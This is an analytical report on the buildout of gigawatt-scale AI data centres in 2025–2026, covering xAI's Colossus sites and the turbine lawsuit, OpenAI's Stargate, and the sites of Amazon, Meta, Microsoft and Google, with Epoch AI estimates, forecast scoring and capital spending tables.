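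There are also some measurements, but they address narrower questions. Thermal images from a drone showed unpermitted turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks after the EPA's statement, but couldn't show what the turbines released. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center told the EPA that four of the region's five ozone monitors were above the federal limit. This shows that Memphis had a smog problem, but many other sources contribute to it. Parameter's *Mississippi Greenlights xAI Natural Gas Plant Amid Local Resistance and Legal Threats* reports that University of Tennessee researchers found xAI's early turbines had made air quality in the Memphis area worse. That is the most direct evidence of harm, though it's hard to know how much weight to give it without the size of the effect.

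The nearest homes are half a mile from the Southaven plant, and an elementary school is a mile away. Residents have also complained about noise. A local group, the Safe and Sound Coalition, collected hundreds of signatures against xAI's projects and wants the company to install noise controls.

#### The defence and the rulings

xAI's main defence is that it relied on what Mississippi had told it. It has also argued that the Constitution doesn't allow private groups to bring this kind of suit. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and the Defense Department said that the data centre was critical to national security, as DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*, reported. In October xAI told an appeals court that the American military was using Grok to choose targets in an ongoing conflict, and asked it to pause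 the suit.

The EPA's leadership has also sided with xAI in court, even though the agency had said that such turbines need permits. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported in July that EPA head Lee Zeldin backed the Justice Department's request to dismiss the case.

Judge Debra Brown has ruled against xAI and the government on the main questions so far. On 19 October she let the government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she denied xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She found that the turbines are not mobile sources under the rules Mississippi has adopted, and that the state regulator's opinion doesn't bind the court. She also upheld citizens' right to sue.

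Her decision removes xAI's central legal argument, but she has not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law. The NAACP wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, SpaceX warned investors that an injunction or the loss of a permit could hurt its AI business.

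### Musk's promises and the dated estimates

When Musk declared Colossus 2 a gigawatt training cluster in January 2026, its IT power was about a quarter of a gigawatt. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates. The last column multiplies IT power by Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4.

| Date | Computing capacity | IT power | Approximate facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 278,000 H100e | 239 MW | 330 MW |
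| January 2026 | 278,000 H100e | 239 MW | 330 MW |
| April 2026 | 556,000 H100e | 490 MW | 690 MW |
| June 2026 | 1,112,000 H100e | 946 MW | 1,320 MW |
| November 2026 | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,246 MW | 1,740 MW |

The site passed a gigawatt of facility power, the more generous measure, between April and June. It did not pass a gigawatt of IT power until November, after Amazon's New Carlisle site had. Musk's claim was therefore at least three months early by facility power and about ten months early by IT power.

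SpaceX's own filings also cast doubt on the gigawatt claim. The first draft lists "the first to build a gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" among the company's achievements, but on the same page gives the combined computing power of both Colossus sites as 0.7 GW. The draft mentions an event of March 2026, so it was written at least two months after Musk's announcement. SpaceX raised the combined figure to about 1.0 GW in its second draft, but that includes Colossus 1, so it doesn't show a single gigawatt cluster either.

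Outside analysts had been too optimistic as well. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected Colossus 2 to become the largest single data centre in the world and to be fully training large models in early 2026. Bisnow reported that the site might reach a gigawatt within three months. In January 2026 Colossus 2 was still smaller than New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, and it did not become the largest until June.

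The longer-range promises are harder to judge:

- **A million chips.** In December 2024 the Memphis chamber of commerce announced that xAI planned to expand Colossus to at least a million GPUs. In June 2026 the two sites had about 670,000 AI chips, made up of 230,000 at Colossus 1 and 440,000 at Colossus 2. If the chips that SpaceXAI added by November were of the same kind as the earlier ones at Colossus 2, the total was then about 810,000. The company could plausibly reach a million in 2027.
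- **Two gigawatts.** The two sites had about 1.6 GW of IT power in November 2026, and Building 3 should bring them to almost 1.9 GW. In facility power they have probably passed 2 GW already. Armstrong's promise had no firm date and looks likely to come true.
- **50 million H100e.** In July 2025 Musk set xAI the goal of having this much computing capacity within five years. The two Colossus sites had 1.75 million H100e in November 2026, or 3.5% of the target.

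The last goal needs slower growth than the recent trend. Getting from 1.75 million to 50 million H100e by July 2030 would take just under five doublings in 44 months, or one about every nine months, while the record for the largest site has been doubling every seven. But the power and money required would be hard to supply. If computing per megawatt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, 50 million H100e would need about 12 GW of IT power, ten times what Colossus 2 has now, and would cost about $470 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate. SpaceX's AI division spent $12.7 billion on capital projects in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At the early 2026 rate, spending $470 billion would take 15 years.

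### Renting Colossus to a rival

xAI built the Colossus sites to train and run Grok. By mid-2026 much of their capacity was working for a competitor. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user of Colossus 1, and as one of three users of Colossus 2 along with SpaceXAI and Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers.

SpaceX signed agreements with Anthropic in May 2026 for computing capacity at both sites. It disclosed the terms in its S-1, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity became available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion over three years.

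That total is far from guaranteed, because either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can therefore count on only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion, at any time. Anthropic could lose a large part of its computing capacity at short notice if SpaceX, a rival, cancelled. The right to cancel may suit both companies while prices and needs are changing quickly, but it makes the agreements a weak basis for investments that take years to pay off.

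A full year of payments to SpaceX comes to $15 billion, almost five times its AI division's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion. That division, which includes the social network X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion the same year. SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for its own models and expected to sign more contracts like this one, according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. It was still training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it filed the S-1.

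The lease also gives Anthropic a stake in the dispute over the turbines. If the court ordered SpaceXAI to shut down the unpermitted turbines in Southaven, Colossus 2 might not have enough power for all three of its users.

### Did the chips pay for themselves within a month?

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* claimed, based on an analysis by the research firm PitchBook, that the deal could let SpaceX recover its investment in AI infrastructure in less than a month. The claim combines Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month with a figure from the first draft of SpaceX's filing, which put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt.

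The arithmetic is correct. Those clusters total 430 MW, which at $2.7 million per megawatt comes to about $1.16 billion, slightly less than one monthly payment. But the per-megawatt figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, which are the most expensive part of an AI data centre.

SpaceX described the $2.7 million as "data center construction costs" and compared it with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million per megawatt. That benchmark is close to the $12 million of Epoch AI's $38 million rate that covers everything except servers and networks. If the benchmark leaves out the computers, SpaceX's own figure must too, or the comparison would make no sense.

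The company's spending also rules out $1.16 billion, the figure used in the payback claim, as the total cost of Colossus 2. Its AI division spent about 18 times that amount, $20.4 billion, on capital projects in the 15 months to March 2026, though not all of it went to Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that the whole of Colossus 2, as it stood in April 2026 with those two clusters, cost $18.6 billion.

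The $2.7 million may still reflect a real saving on construction. Reusing a warehouse is cheaper than building a new data centre, and renting turbines moves some of the cost of power from capital spending to running costs. SpaceX did not say whether the figure includes the purchase of the warehouse, the turbines or the batteries. It removed the number from its second draft, which says only that construction costs were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks".

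The payback period is much longer when based on Epoch AI's estimates of total cost. Colossus 1 cost about $12.9 billion, which Anthropic's payments would cover in ten months. Both sites together, at their June 2026 size, cost about $48.7 billion, which would take 39 months to cover, slightly longer than the lease. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, so the payback period is somewhere between ten and 39 months. Electricity, staff and interest would lengthen it.

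## What has OpenAI's Stargate delivered?

While xAI bought its own buildings and chips, OpenAI set out to get far more capacity through partners, in a project called Stargate. Nearly two years later, Stargate has produced one very large data centre, in Abilene, Texas, which had an estimated 824 MW of IT power in late November 2026. Six other US sites had no working computers yet when satellites last photographed them, between February and July 2026.

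### From one company to many contracts

When OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, they called it a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion" over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX would provide the first equity. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The written announcement gave no figures for each investor's contribution or for computing capacity, although OpenAI later described Stargate as a "10-gigawatt commitment" made in January.

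The joint company started slowly. By mid-2025 it had reportedly signed no contracts, and Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. SoftBank's finance chief admitted in August that the project had run into difficulties, as Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025) noted.

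Stargate grew through separate deals. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity, in a partnership worth more than $300 billion over five years. In September OpenAI announced five new sites, three with Oracle and two with SoftBank. By then it was calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform". Oracle was to finance its three sites, according to a New York Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025). SoftBank had taken financial responsibility for the whole project in January, but was leading only two of the five new sites. A sixth new site, in Michigan, followed in October.

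Most sites involve a chain of companies. In Michigan, Related Digital develops the campus, Oracle rents it and fills it with computers, and OpenAI is Oracle's customer (Pitcock, 2025, *Oracle is Set to Power on New Data Center in Michigan*). In New Mexico, Oracle's lease runs for 18 years, according to Cleanview. In Milam County, Texas, by contrast, SoftBank is to own the chips, and its subsidiary SB Energy is building the site. OpenAI and SoftBank put a combined $1 billion into SB Energy in January 2026 (Pattanaik, 2026, *SoftBank and OpenAI commit $1bn to SB Energy*).

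### Abilene, building by building

Developers first planned a cryptocurrency mine at the Abilene site, and builders were clearing land for the data centre by May 2024, almost eight months before Stargate was announced. A joint venture of Crusoe and two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, owns the data centre, according to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026). Another company, Lancium, runs the campus. Baxtel reports that Crusoe constructs the buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computers for OpenAI.

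The campus has eight buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power and 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0 | 0 MW | 0 | Oracle was delivering the first racks |
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe announcement, satellite image |
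| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | State filing, satellite image |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | Estimate from images and an Oracle post |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | Statement by Oracle |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | Projection from earlier buildings |

The last row is the least certain. On 10 September Oracle told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI assumed Building 8 would take as long to finish as Building 3 had taken from a similar stage. The confirmed figure is therefore 618 MW.

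Such estimates can count buildings as running too early. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that four buildings were running, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Days later, Oracle posted that only 200 MW was operational, which is the IT power of two buildings, and Epoch AI halved its estimate. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from above since March, but Epoch AI now thinks they took about two more months to start running.

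If the November estimate is right, the campus took 29 months from land clearing to full operation. That completion date is later than the mid-2026 date PFI had reported, but it meets the end-of-year deadline that *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) gave for the last six buildings. Colossus 2 was running on more power than this about 15 months after xAI bought the warehouse, though xAI didn't start from bare land. Abilene is now the second-largest AI data centre in the world by computing capacity, after Colossus 2.

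The site's electricity comes mainly from the regional grid. A 200 MW substation from 2022, which the builders expanded in 2024, could supply the first two buildings while work continued on a much larger substation. The site also has a 350 MW gas plant. Oracle has described the plant as backup, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a visit in 2025, "We're burning gas to run this data center." The plant could supply less than a third of the 1.2 GW of facility power the full campus needs.

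### The expansion that Microsoft took over

In September 2025 OpenAI said it might add 600 MW near the Abilene campus, but it dropped the plan in March 2026. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that negotiations had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns* adds that OpenAI had been reluctant to provide demand forecasts.

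Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", according to 3DTested. But Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, soon confirmed the main point, writing that the company had considered expanding the site but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations".

OpenAI's four other sites with Oracle have 5.0 GW of planned IT power between them, more than the 4.5 GW in the July 2025 agreement, so the two companies could meet that target without expanding Abilene. This fits Katti's explanation, but trouble over financing could still have been one reason to prefer the other sites.

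Meta considered leasing the land, and Nvidia helped arrange Meta's talks with Crusoe, but Microsoft took it. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and was once its only cloud provider. Crusoe (2026) announced on 27 March that it would build two data centre buildings for Microsoft next to OpenAI's eight, with 900 MW of capacity and their own power plant. Epoch AI expects both buildings to be running by November 2027, with 1.5 million H100e. Because the chips will be newer, that is about 50% more computing than OpenAI has next door, using less power.

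OpenAI was still short of capacity six months later. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026), both companies were reportedly looking for sites of just 20 to 30 MW because their gigawatt projects were lagging. Such a site has at most about 30% of the power of one Abilene building. The expansion wouldn't have helped by then, since even Microsoft's version won't be ready until late 2027.

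### The seven US sites

The table combines Epoch AI's April 2026 survey with its later pages on individual sites, including *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*. OpenAI is the user of all seven sites.

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned IT power | Last observed state | Projected completion | Power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 824 MW | Six buildings confirmed, two more probably running | November 2026 | Grid and on-site gas |
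| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 1,400 MW | April 2026: steel frames for three of ten buildings | November 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK, BorderPlex | Oracle | 1,750 MW | June 2026: structural work, no finished roofs | End of 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 857 MW | March 2026: steel and roofing on first building | End of 2028 | On-site, type unknown |
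| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 902 MW | July 2026: two buildings half roofed | End of 2028 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 988 MW | March 2026: groundwork for first building | End of 2028 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank, Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 300 MW (facility power) | February 2026: some land cleared | Unknown | Probably grid |

Shackelford and New Mexico, the two largest sites, depend on gas and account for almost half of the planned power. As at Colossus, generating power on site saves time but probably costs more. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, the New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, will use up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it.

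The SoftBank sites are furthest behind their original schedule. In September 2025 OpenAI said that Lordstown, Ohio, was on track to operate in 2026, and that Lordstown and Milam could together reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by March 2027. Images of Lordstown from February 2026 showed no large-scale data centre construction, and the site is now mainly a factory for servers and other equipment. Epoch AI doesn't expect Milam to be complete until the end of 2028.

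Lordstown has also banned future data centres. The Michigan site has met local opposition, and Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* called Project Jupiter "controversial". OpenAI has started making promises to communities in advance. For a planned site in Effingham County, Georgia, it said it would pay the full cost of its electricity supply and use less power when grid demand is high. In August 2026 it agreed to follow Texas's standards for data centres, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Abbott Says OpenAI Commits to Comply with Texas Data Center Standards* (2026).

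### How much of the $500 billion is there?

Abilene is the only finished part of these seven sites. Epoch AI puts its cost at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion planned over four years, almost half of which have passed. The two buildings running at the end of 2025 represented only $7.8 billion. OpenAI and its partners had also spent money on unfinished buildings by then, but computers make up most of the cost and go in last. The $100 billion they were to start deploying "immediately" had therefore produced very little working capacity in the first year. OpenAI also counts some projects with CoreWeave as part of Stargate, so the total is somewhat higher.

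Another 5.9 GW of IT power is under construction at five sites, not counting Lordstown. Epoch AI estimates that the five sites will cost $223 billion when complete. With Abilene, the total would be about $255 billion, half of what OpenAI and SoftBank announced.

Epoch AI's standard rate of $38 billion per gigawatt may be too low for these sites. Vantage has budgeted $25 billion for Shackelford, according to Bisnow, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a cost of more than $15 billion for Port Washington. Developers' budgets usually exclude the computers. If these do, they come to about $17 billion to $18 billion per gigawatt of IT power, compared with the $12 billion that Epoch AI allows. Using the higher figure for all six sites would raise the total to almost $300 billion.

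The companies' own totals are higher still. According to Reuters, by 30 October 2025 they had announced more than $450 billion for over 8 GW, or about $56 billion per gigawatt. It isn't clear what the total includes. The $300 billion for the Oracle partnership, for example, could be partly rent that OpenAI will pay, in which case the total would count some of the same buildings and chips twice.

The 10 GW target looks more attainable than the $500 billion. The seven sites covered by Epoch AI add up to just over 9 GW of facility power, but less than 7 GW of that is for the computers. OpenAI did not say whether its target refers to total facility power or only the power for the computers.

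OpenAI has also planned two much larger sites. In August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). In July it said it was contracting for 3.2 GW in Georgia, but OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* gives delivery dates between 2028 and 2032, so much of this may arrive after Stargate's four years are over. Together, these two projects have more planned capacity than the seven earlier sites combined.

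In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that Stargate was "more than pure ambition" and that there was still enough time to finish it by 2029. But it cautioned that plans can change even after construction starts, as they did at Abilene. It also noted that nobody had financed or equipped a project this large before, and that local opposition could stop or delay some sites.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* notes that earlier projects typically took two to two and a half years to get from land clearing to a gigawatt. At that pace, Milam would reach a gigawatt in early 2028, but Epoch AI allowed almost another year for delays. It also added a year to the dates for New Mexico and Michigan.

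Shackelford's schedule is tighter. Vantage originally promised to deliver the first building in late 2026, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* now cites a construction date of February 2027 and projects that the building will be running that August. The other nine would then have to follow within 15 months, which would require adding about 85 MW a month. Abilene added about 55 MW a month after its first building opened.

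## What did Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google build, and who finished on time?

In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass a gigawatt of power between January and July 2026. According to its later estimates, all five were late, and two were still short of a gigawatt at the end of November 2026. Two of the five were Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Abilene site. The other three belonged to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which had each chosen a different way to build. Google, which spread its chips over many smaller sites, had none of the five.

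The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates for the main sites, with one of Google's for comparison.

| Site | User | Chips | First building running | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | June 2025 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | Meta | Nvidia B300 | October 2025 | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Microsoft, probably OpenAI | Nvidia B200 | October 2025 | 636 MW | 769,000 |
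| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Microsoft, probably OpenAI | Nvidia B200 | April 2026 | 369 MW | 446,000 |
| New Albany, Ohio (Google) | Possibly Google DeepMind | Google TPUs | April 2024 | 333 MW | 324,000 |

### Amazon's own chips in Indiana

Amazon began clearing farmland outside New Carlisle in February 2024. In *At Amazon’s biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*, Weise and Metz describe seven buildings, each larger than a football stadium, on what had been an empty cornfield a year earlier. Amazon planned about 30 buildings, with fibre connecting all the computers into one machine.

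The site is unusual mainly because it uses Trainium2 chips. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of them were running in Indiana, which fits the seven buildings that Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists as operating then. Those chips are equivalent to 300,000 H100e, so each does about 0.6 times as much arithmetic as an H100. The site also has less computing capacity per megawatt, at about 790 H100e compared with 1,210 at Fairwater Atlanta.

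Amazon also cools the computers directly with air, without the rows of chillers that surround most AI data centres. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

Amazon added buildings at its Indiana site in batches, raising IT power from 398 MW in June 2025 to 626 MW in December, 910 MW in March 2026 and 1,037 MW in October. Epoch AI expects another 14 buildings with the newer Trainium3 chips to start running in March 2028, bringing the site to 1,925 MW. With cooling and other overhead, that would be about 2.3 GW, close to the 2.2 GW that Weise and Metz report for the finished complex. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of another Amazon site, in Madison County, Mississippi, which had 284 MW of IT power by June 2025.

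### Meta's tents in Ohio

Meta built Prometheus from whatever facilities it could get ready quickly. The site runs the length of a business park in New Albany, Ohio, and combines ordinary data centres, buildings leased from the developers QTS and Vantage, and large weatherproof tents full of computers. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the site's IT power grew from 76 MW in October 2025 to 368 MW in January 2026.

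The tents were built faster than the power plants needed to run them. On 31 August 2026, an infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents beside a new gas plant, Socrates South, while the two next to them were cold. Turbines with about 69% of the plant's 200 MW capacity were running, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating. Another 12 finished tents to the north had no running power plant to supply them. Six of those may not get power until July 2028, when a third gas plant should be ready.

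The drone evidence supports an estimate of 471 MW. The 676 MW in the table assumes that Socrates South and its neighbour, Socrates North, were both fully running by 30 November, as planning documents suggested. Nobody had confirmed that when Epoch AI made the estimate.

Because of the wait for power, Prometheus probably never held the record for the largest site by computing capacity. In June 2026, Epoch AI credited it with the record in both February, at 490,000 H100e, and May, at 760,000. Epoch's newer estimate for both months is 419,000, apparently because it no longer thinks the tents were running by then. New Carlisle was larger in both months. The growth trend barely changes, since New Carlisle was almost as large as Epoch had estimated Prometheus to be.

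### Microsoft's linked sites

Microsoft designed Fairwater as a standard data centre that it could build in different states and link together. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025), the Atlanta site is on a 615-acre campus that QTS developed in Fayetteville, Georgia, and Microsoft was the first tenant to start operating there. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* records that two buildings were running by October 2025 and two more by June 2026. Two more shells are under construction on the campus, but it isn't clear whether they are for Microsoft.

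Microsoft tries to keep cables short inside each site. It put the computers on two floors, so racks sit above one another as well as side by side, and connected all the GPUs to one network. Each rack draws about 140 kilowatts. In Atlanta, Microsoft chose a place with a reliable grid supply and left out the on-site generators and backup power that would normally protect the GPUs, which saved money and time. The owners of Prometheus and Colossus did almost the reverse and brought in gas turbines.

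Microsoft says it laid more than 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year to connect its sites. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, put Microsoft's deals with fibre companies at over $10 billion, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Microsoft wants the network both for large training runs and for moving smaller jobs to wherever chips are free. The second use would justify much of the fibre even if Microsoft never trained a model across two states.

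### Google's many medium-sized sites

In June 2026, Epoch AI's data covered 17 Google sites, including several under construction. The largest operating site, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100e, less than half of New Carlisle's capacity.

Google kept adding buildings of 70 to 110 MW in many places rather than opening one giant campus, so its growth attracted less attention than Musk's or OpenAI's. In New Albany, for example, it opened four buildings between April 2024 and October 2025 and filled them with several generations of TPU, raising the site's IT power from 67 MW to 333 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Google New Albany*.

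Counting sites one at a time also makes Google look smaller than it is. Epoch AI's *Google Columbus* and *Google Lancaster* cover two more sites in central Ohio. Together with New Albany, these sites have 773 MW of IT power and 786,000 H100e, slightly more computing capacity than Fairwater Atlanta. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* treats Google's Columbus-area sites as one regional cluster and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of over a gigawatt, with only about 500 MW for AI. The two estimates differ on how much of the capacity is for AI, but both place the region among the largest concentrations of AI computing in the world.

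Google may be moving towards bigger sites too. Epoch AI expects Goodnight, a campus Crusoe is developing, to give Google about 2 million H100e by October 2027.

### How one model can train in several places

Whether Google's three Ohio sites are worth as much as one large site depends partly on whether they can train a model together. To do that, the sites divide the training data among themselves, as the chips in one cluster do. After each step they have to exchange gradients, numbers that give the direction and size of the next adjustment to each of the model's parameters. The time this takes is roughly:

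time per exchange = signal travel time + size of the gradients ÷ bandwidth

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers an extreme case, a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites along 4,800 km of fibre. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients of a model with 72 trillion parameters come to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link carrying 6 × 10¹⁵ bits a second would send them in 0.19 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel. Since each training step would take almost five seconds, the exchange would lengthen the run by less than 5%.

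The link would need 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. But the researchers estimated that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres, so developers can afford the bandwidth. Some methods also need less bandwidth because they exchange gradients less often.

Real examples of splitting training across sites are more modest. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings close together, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Long links add points of failure and make the software harder to manage, and building in several states requires several sets of permits. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses as long as they can find the power.

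Even so, the option of pooling sites weakens the link between the largest site and the largest model. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites had a combined 1,005 MW of IT power by mid-June 2026, months before any single site reached a gigawatt by that measure. Together they have 1.2 million H100e, more than Abilene. Microsoft could pool this capacity, but that isn't evidence that it has trained a model that way. The owner of a very large site may also divide it among customers, as SpaceXAI does with Colossus 2. The ranking of sites is therefore a better guide to how fast companies can build than to who can train the biggest model.

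### Scoring the gigawatt forecasts

Epoch AI's November 2025 forecast was for total facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead. Its data on construction speeds use the same measure, but its 2026 rankings use IT power, so comparing the forecast with those rankings makes the forecast look less accurate than it was.

The table shows when each site reached a gigawatt by both measures. The facility power figures use Epoch AI's usual overhead factors, except at Abilene, where they use 147 MW per building.

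| Site | Forecast | 1 GW of facility power | 1 GW of IT power | Facility power, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | October 2026 | 1,240 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | November 2026 | 1,740 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Not reached | Not reached | 760 MW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Projected for July 2027 | Projected for July 2028 | 810 MW |
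| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (unconfirmed) | Not planned | 1,180 MW |

Three of the five sites had passed a gigawatt of facility power, the measure that Epoch AI used, between two and four months late. Only two had passed a gigawatt of IT power, both about nine months after the forecast date. Abilene is one of the three only if its last two buildings are counted, because the six that Oracle has confirmed need only about 880 MW.

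The result also depends on the overhead assumed. At 50%, the top of Epoch AI's range, Prometheus would have just reached a gigawatt at the end of November if its gas plants started on time, and Fairwater Atlanta would have had about 950 MW.

The two sites that missed did so for different reasons. Microsoft had all four Atlanta buildings running by June, three months after the forecast date, but Epoch AI now thinks they need less power than it previously thought. Epoch AI had called the site "borderline" from the start. At Prometheus, Epoch AI changed what it counts as part of the site. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives the earlier projection of growth from 319 MW to more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. That projection started from a conventional Meta data centre dating from 2017. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, an industry expert said in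 April 2026 that the older buildings and the first tent were not part of the AI project, so Epoch AI removed them. Adding the 319 MW back would give Prometheus about 760 MW of facility power in May and 1,130 MW in late November. It would still have been late, but by months instead of more than a year.

Epoch AI expects its dates for 80% of the leading sites to be within three months of the true date, so a delay of two or three months is within its margin of error. But if the errors were random, some sites would have finished early, and none did. The forecasts seem to have been too optimistic about the last stage of construction, when a building looks finished from above but its computers aren't yet running.

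Delays are common across the industry. The research firm Sightline Climate found that 26% of the 110 data-centre projects due in 2025 were late and another 10% had quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). The gigawatt sites were still quick for their size. New Carlisle took 25 months from land clearing to a gigawatt of facility power, and Colossus 2 took at most 16, although xAI had projected 12.

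Epoch AI's short-term forecast for Fairwater Wisconsin was close. It expected the first phase in March 2026, and the first building started on 16 April. Expected completion has moved from September 2027 to May 2028, partly because Microsoft changed the design. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports new groundwork for nine more buildings, on land Microsoft had already graded for an earlier plan.

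### Hyperion's moving date

Meta's larger project, Hyperion, has slipped the most. Meta started clearing land in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024, the month it announced a $10 billion investment there (Fortune, 2026). It has since raised its commitment to more than $50 billion and the planned size to 5 GW of IT power (Louisiana Economic Development, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*).

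| Date of estimate | First capacity | Later capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | First phase in January 2028 | Completion date unclear |
| Mid-2026 | 1,676 MW in January 2028 | None given |
| 27 November 2026 | 1,117 MW at the end of 2028 | 2,064 MW at the end of 2029 |

The expected start moved back by almost a year, and the projected size grew. The larger figure is only about 40% of what Meta plans.

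Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now ties the opening of Meta's campus to two gas plants next to it, which the utility Entergy expects to finish by the end of 2028. Meta's builders did not cause the delay. Satellite images from September 2026 show three of the nine buildings complete, with their cooling almost installed. If nothing runs before the plants are finished, the first buildings will have stood ready for about two years. Some computers may start sooner, because Epoch AI's date is for all nine buildings, not for the first one.

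To power the full campus, Entergy plans to build seven gas plants in addition to the three already approved, and Meta agreed in March 2026 to pay for them. Fortune puts the capacity of all ten at 7.5 GW, which would increase Louisiana's total generating capacity by more than 30%.

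## How much did the companies spend, and what did the money buy?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $416 billion on capital projects in 2025, two thirds more than in 2024. They plan to spend well over $700 billion in 2026. The table is based mainly on Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) updates the figures to September 2026.

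| Company | 2024 | 2025 | July to September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $83.9 billion | $134.7 billion | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Microsoft | about $76 billion | $118 billion | $45.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $52.5 billion | $91.4 billion | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $39.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
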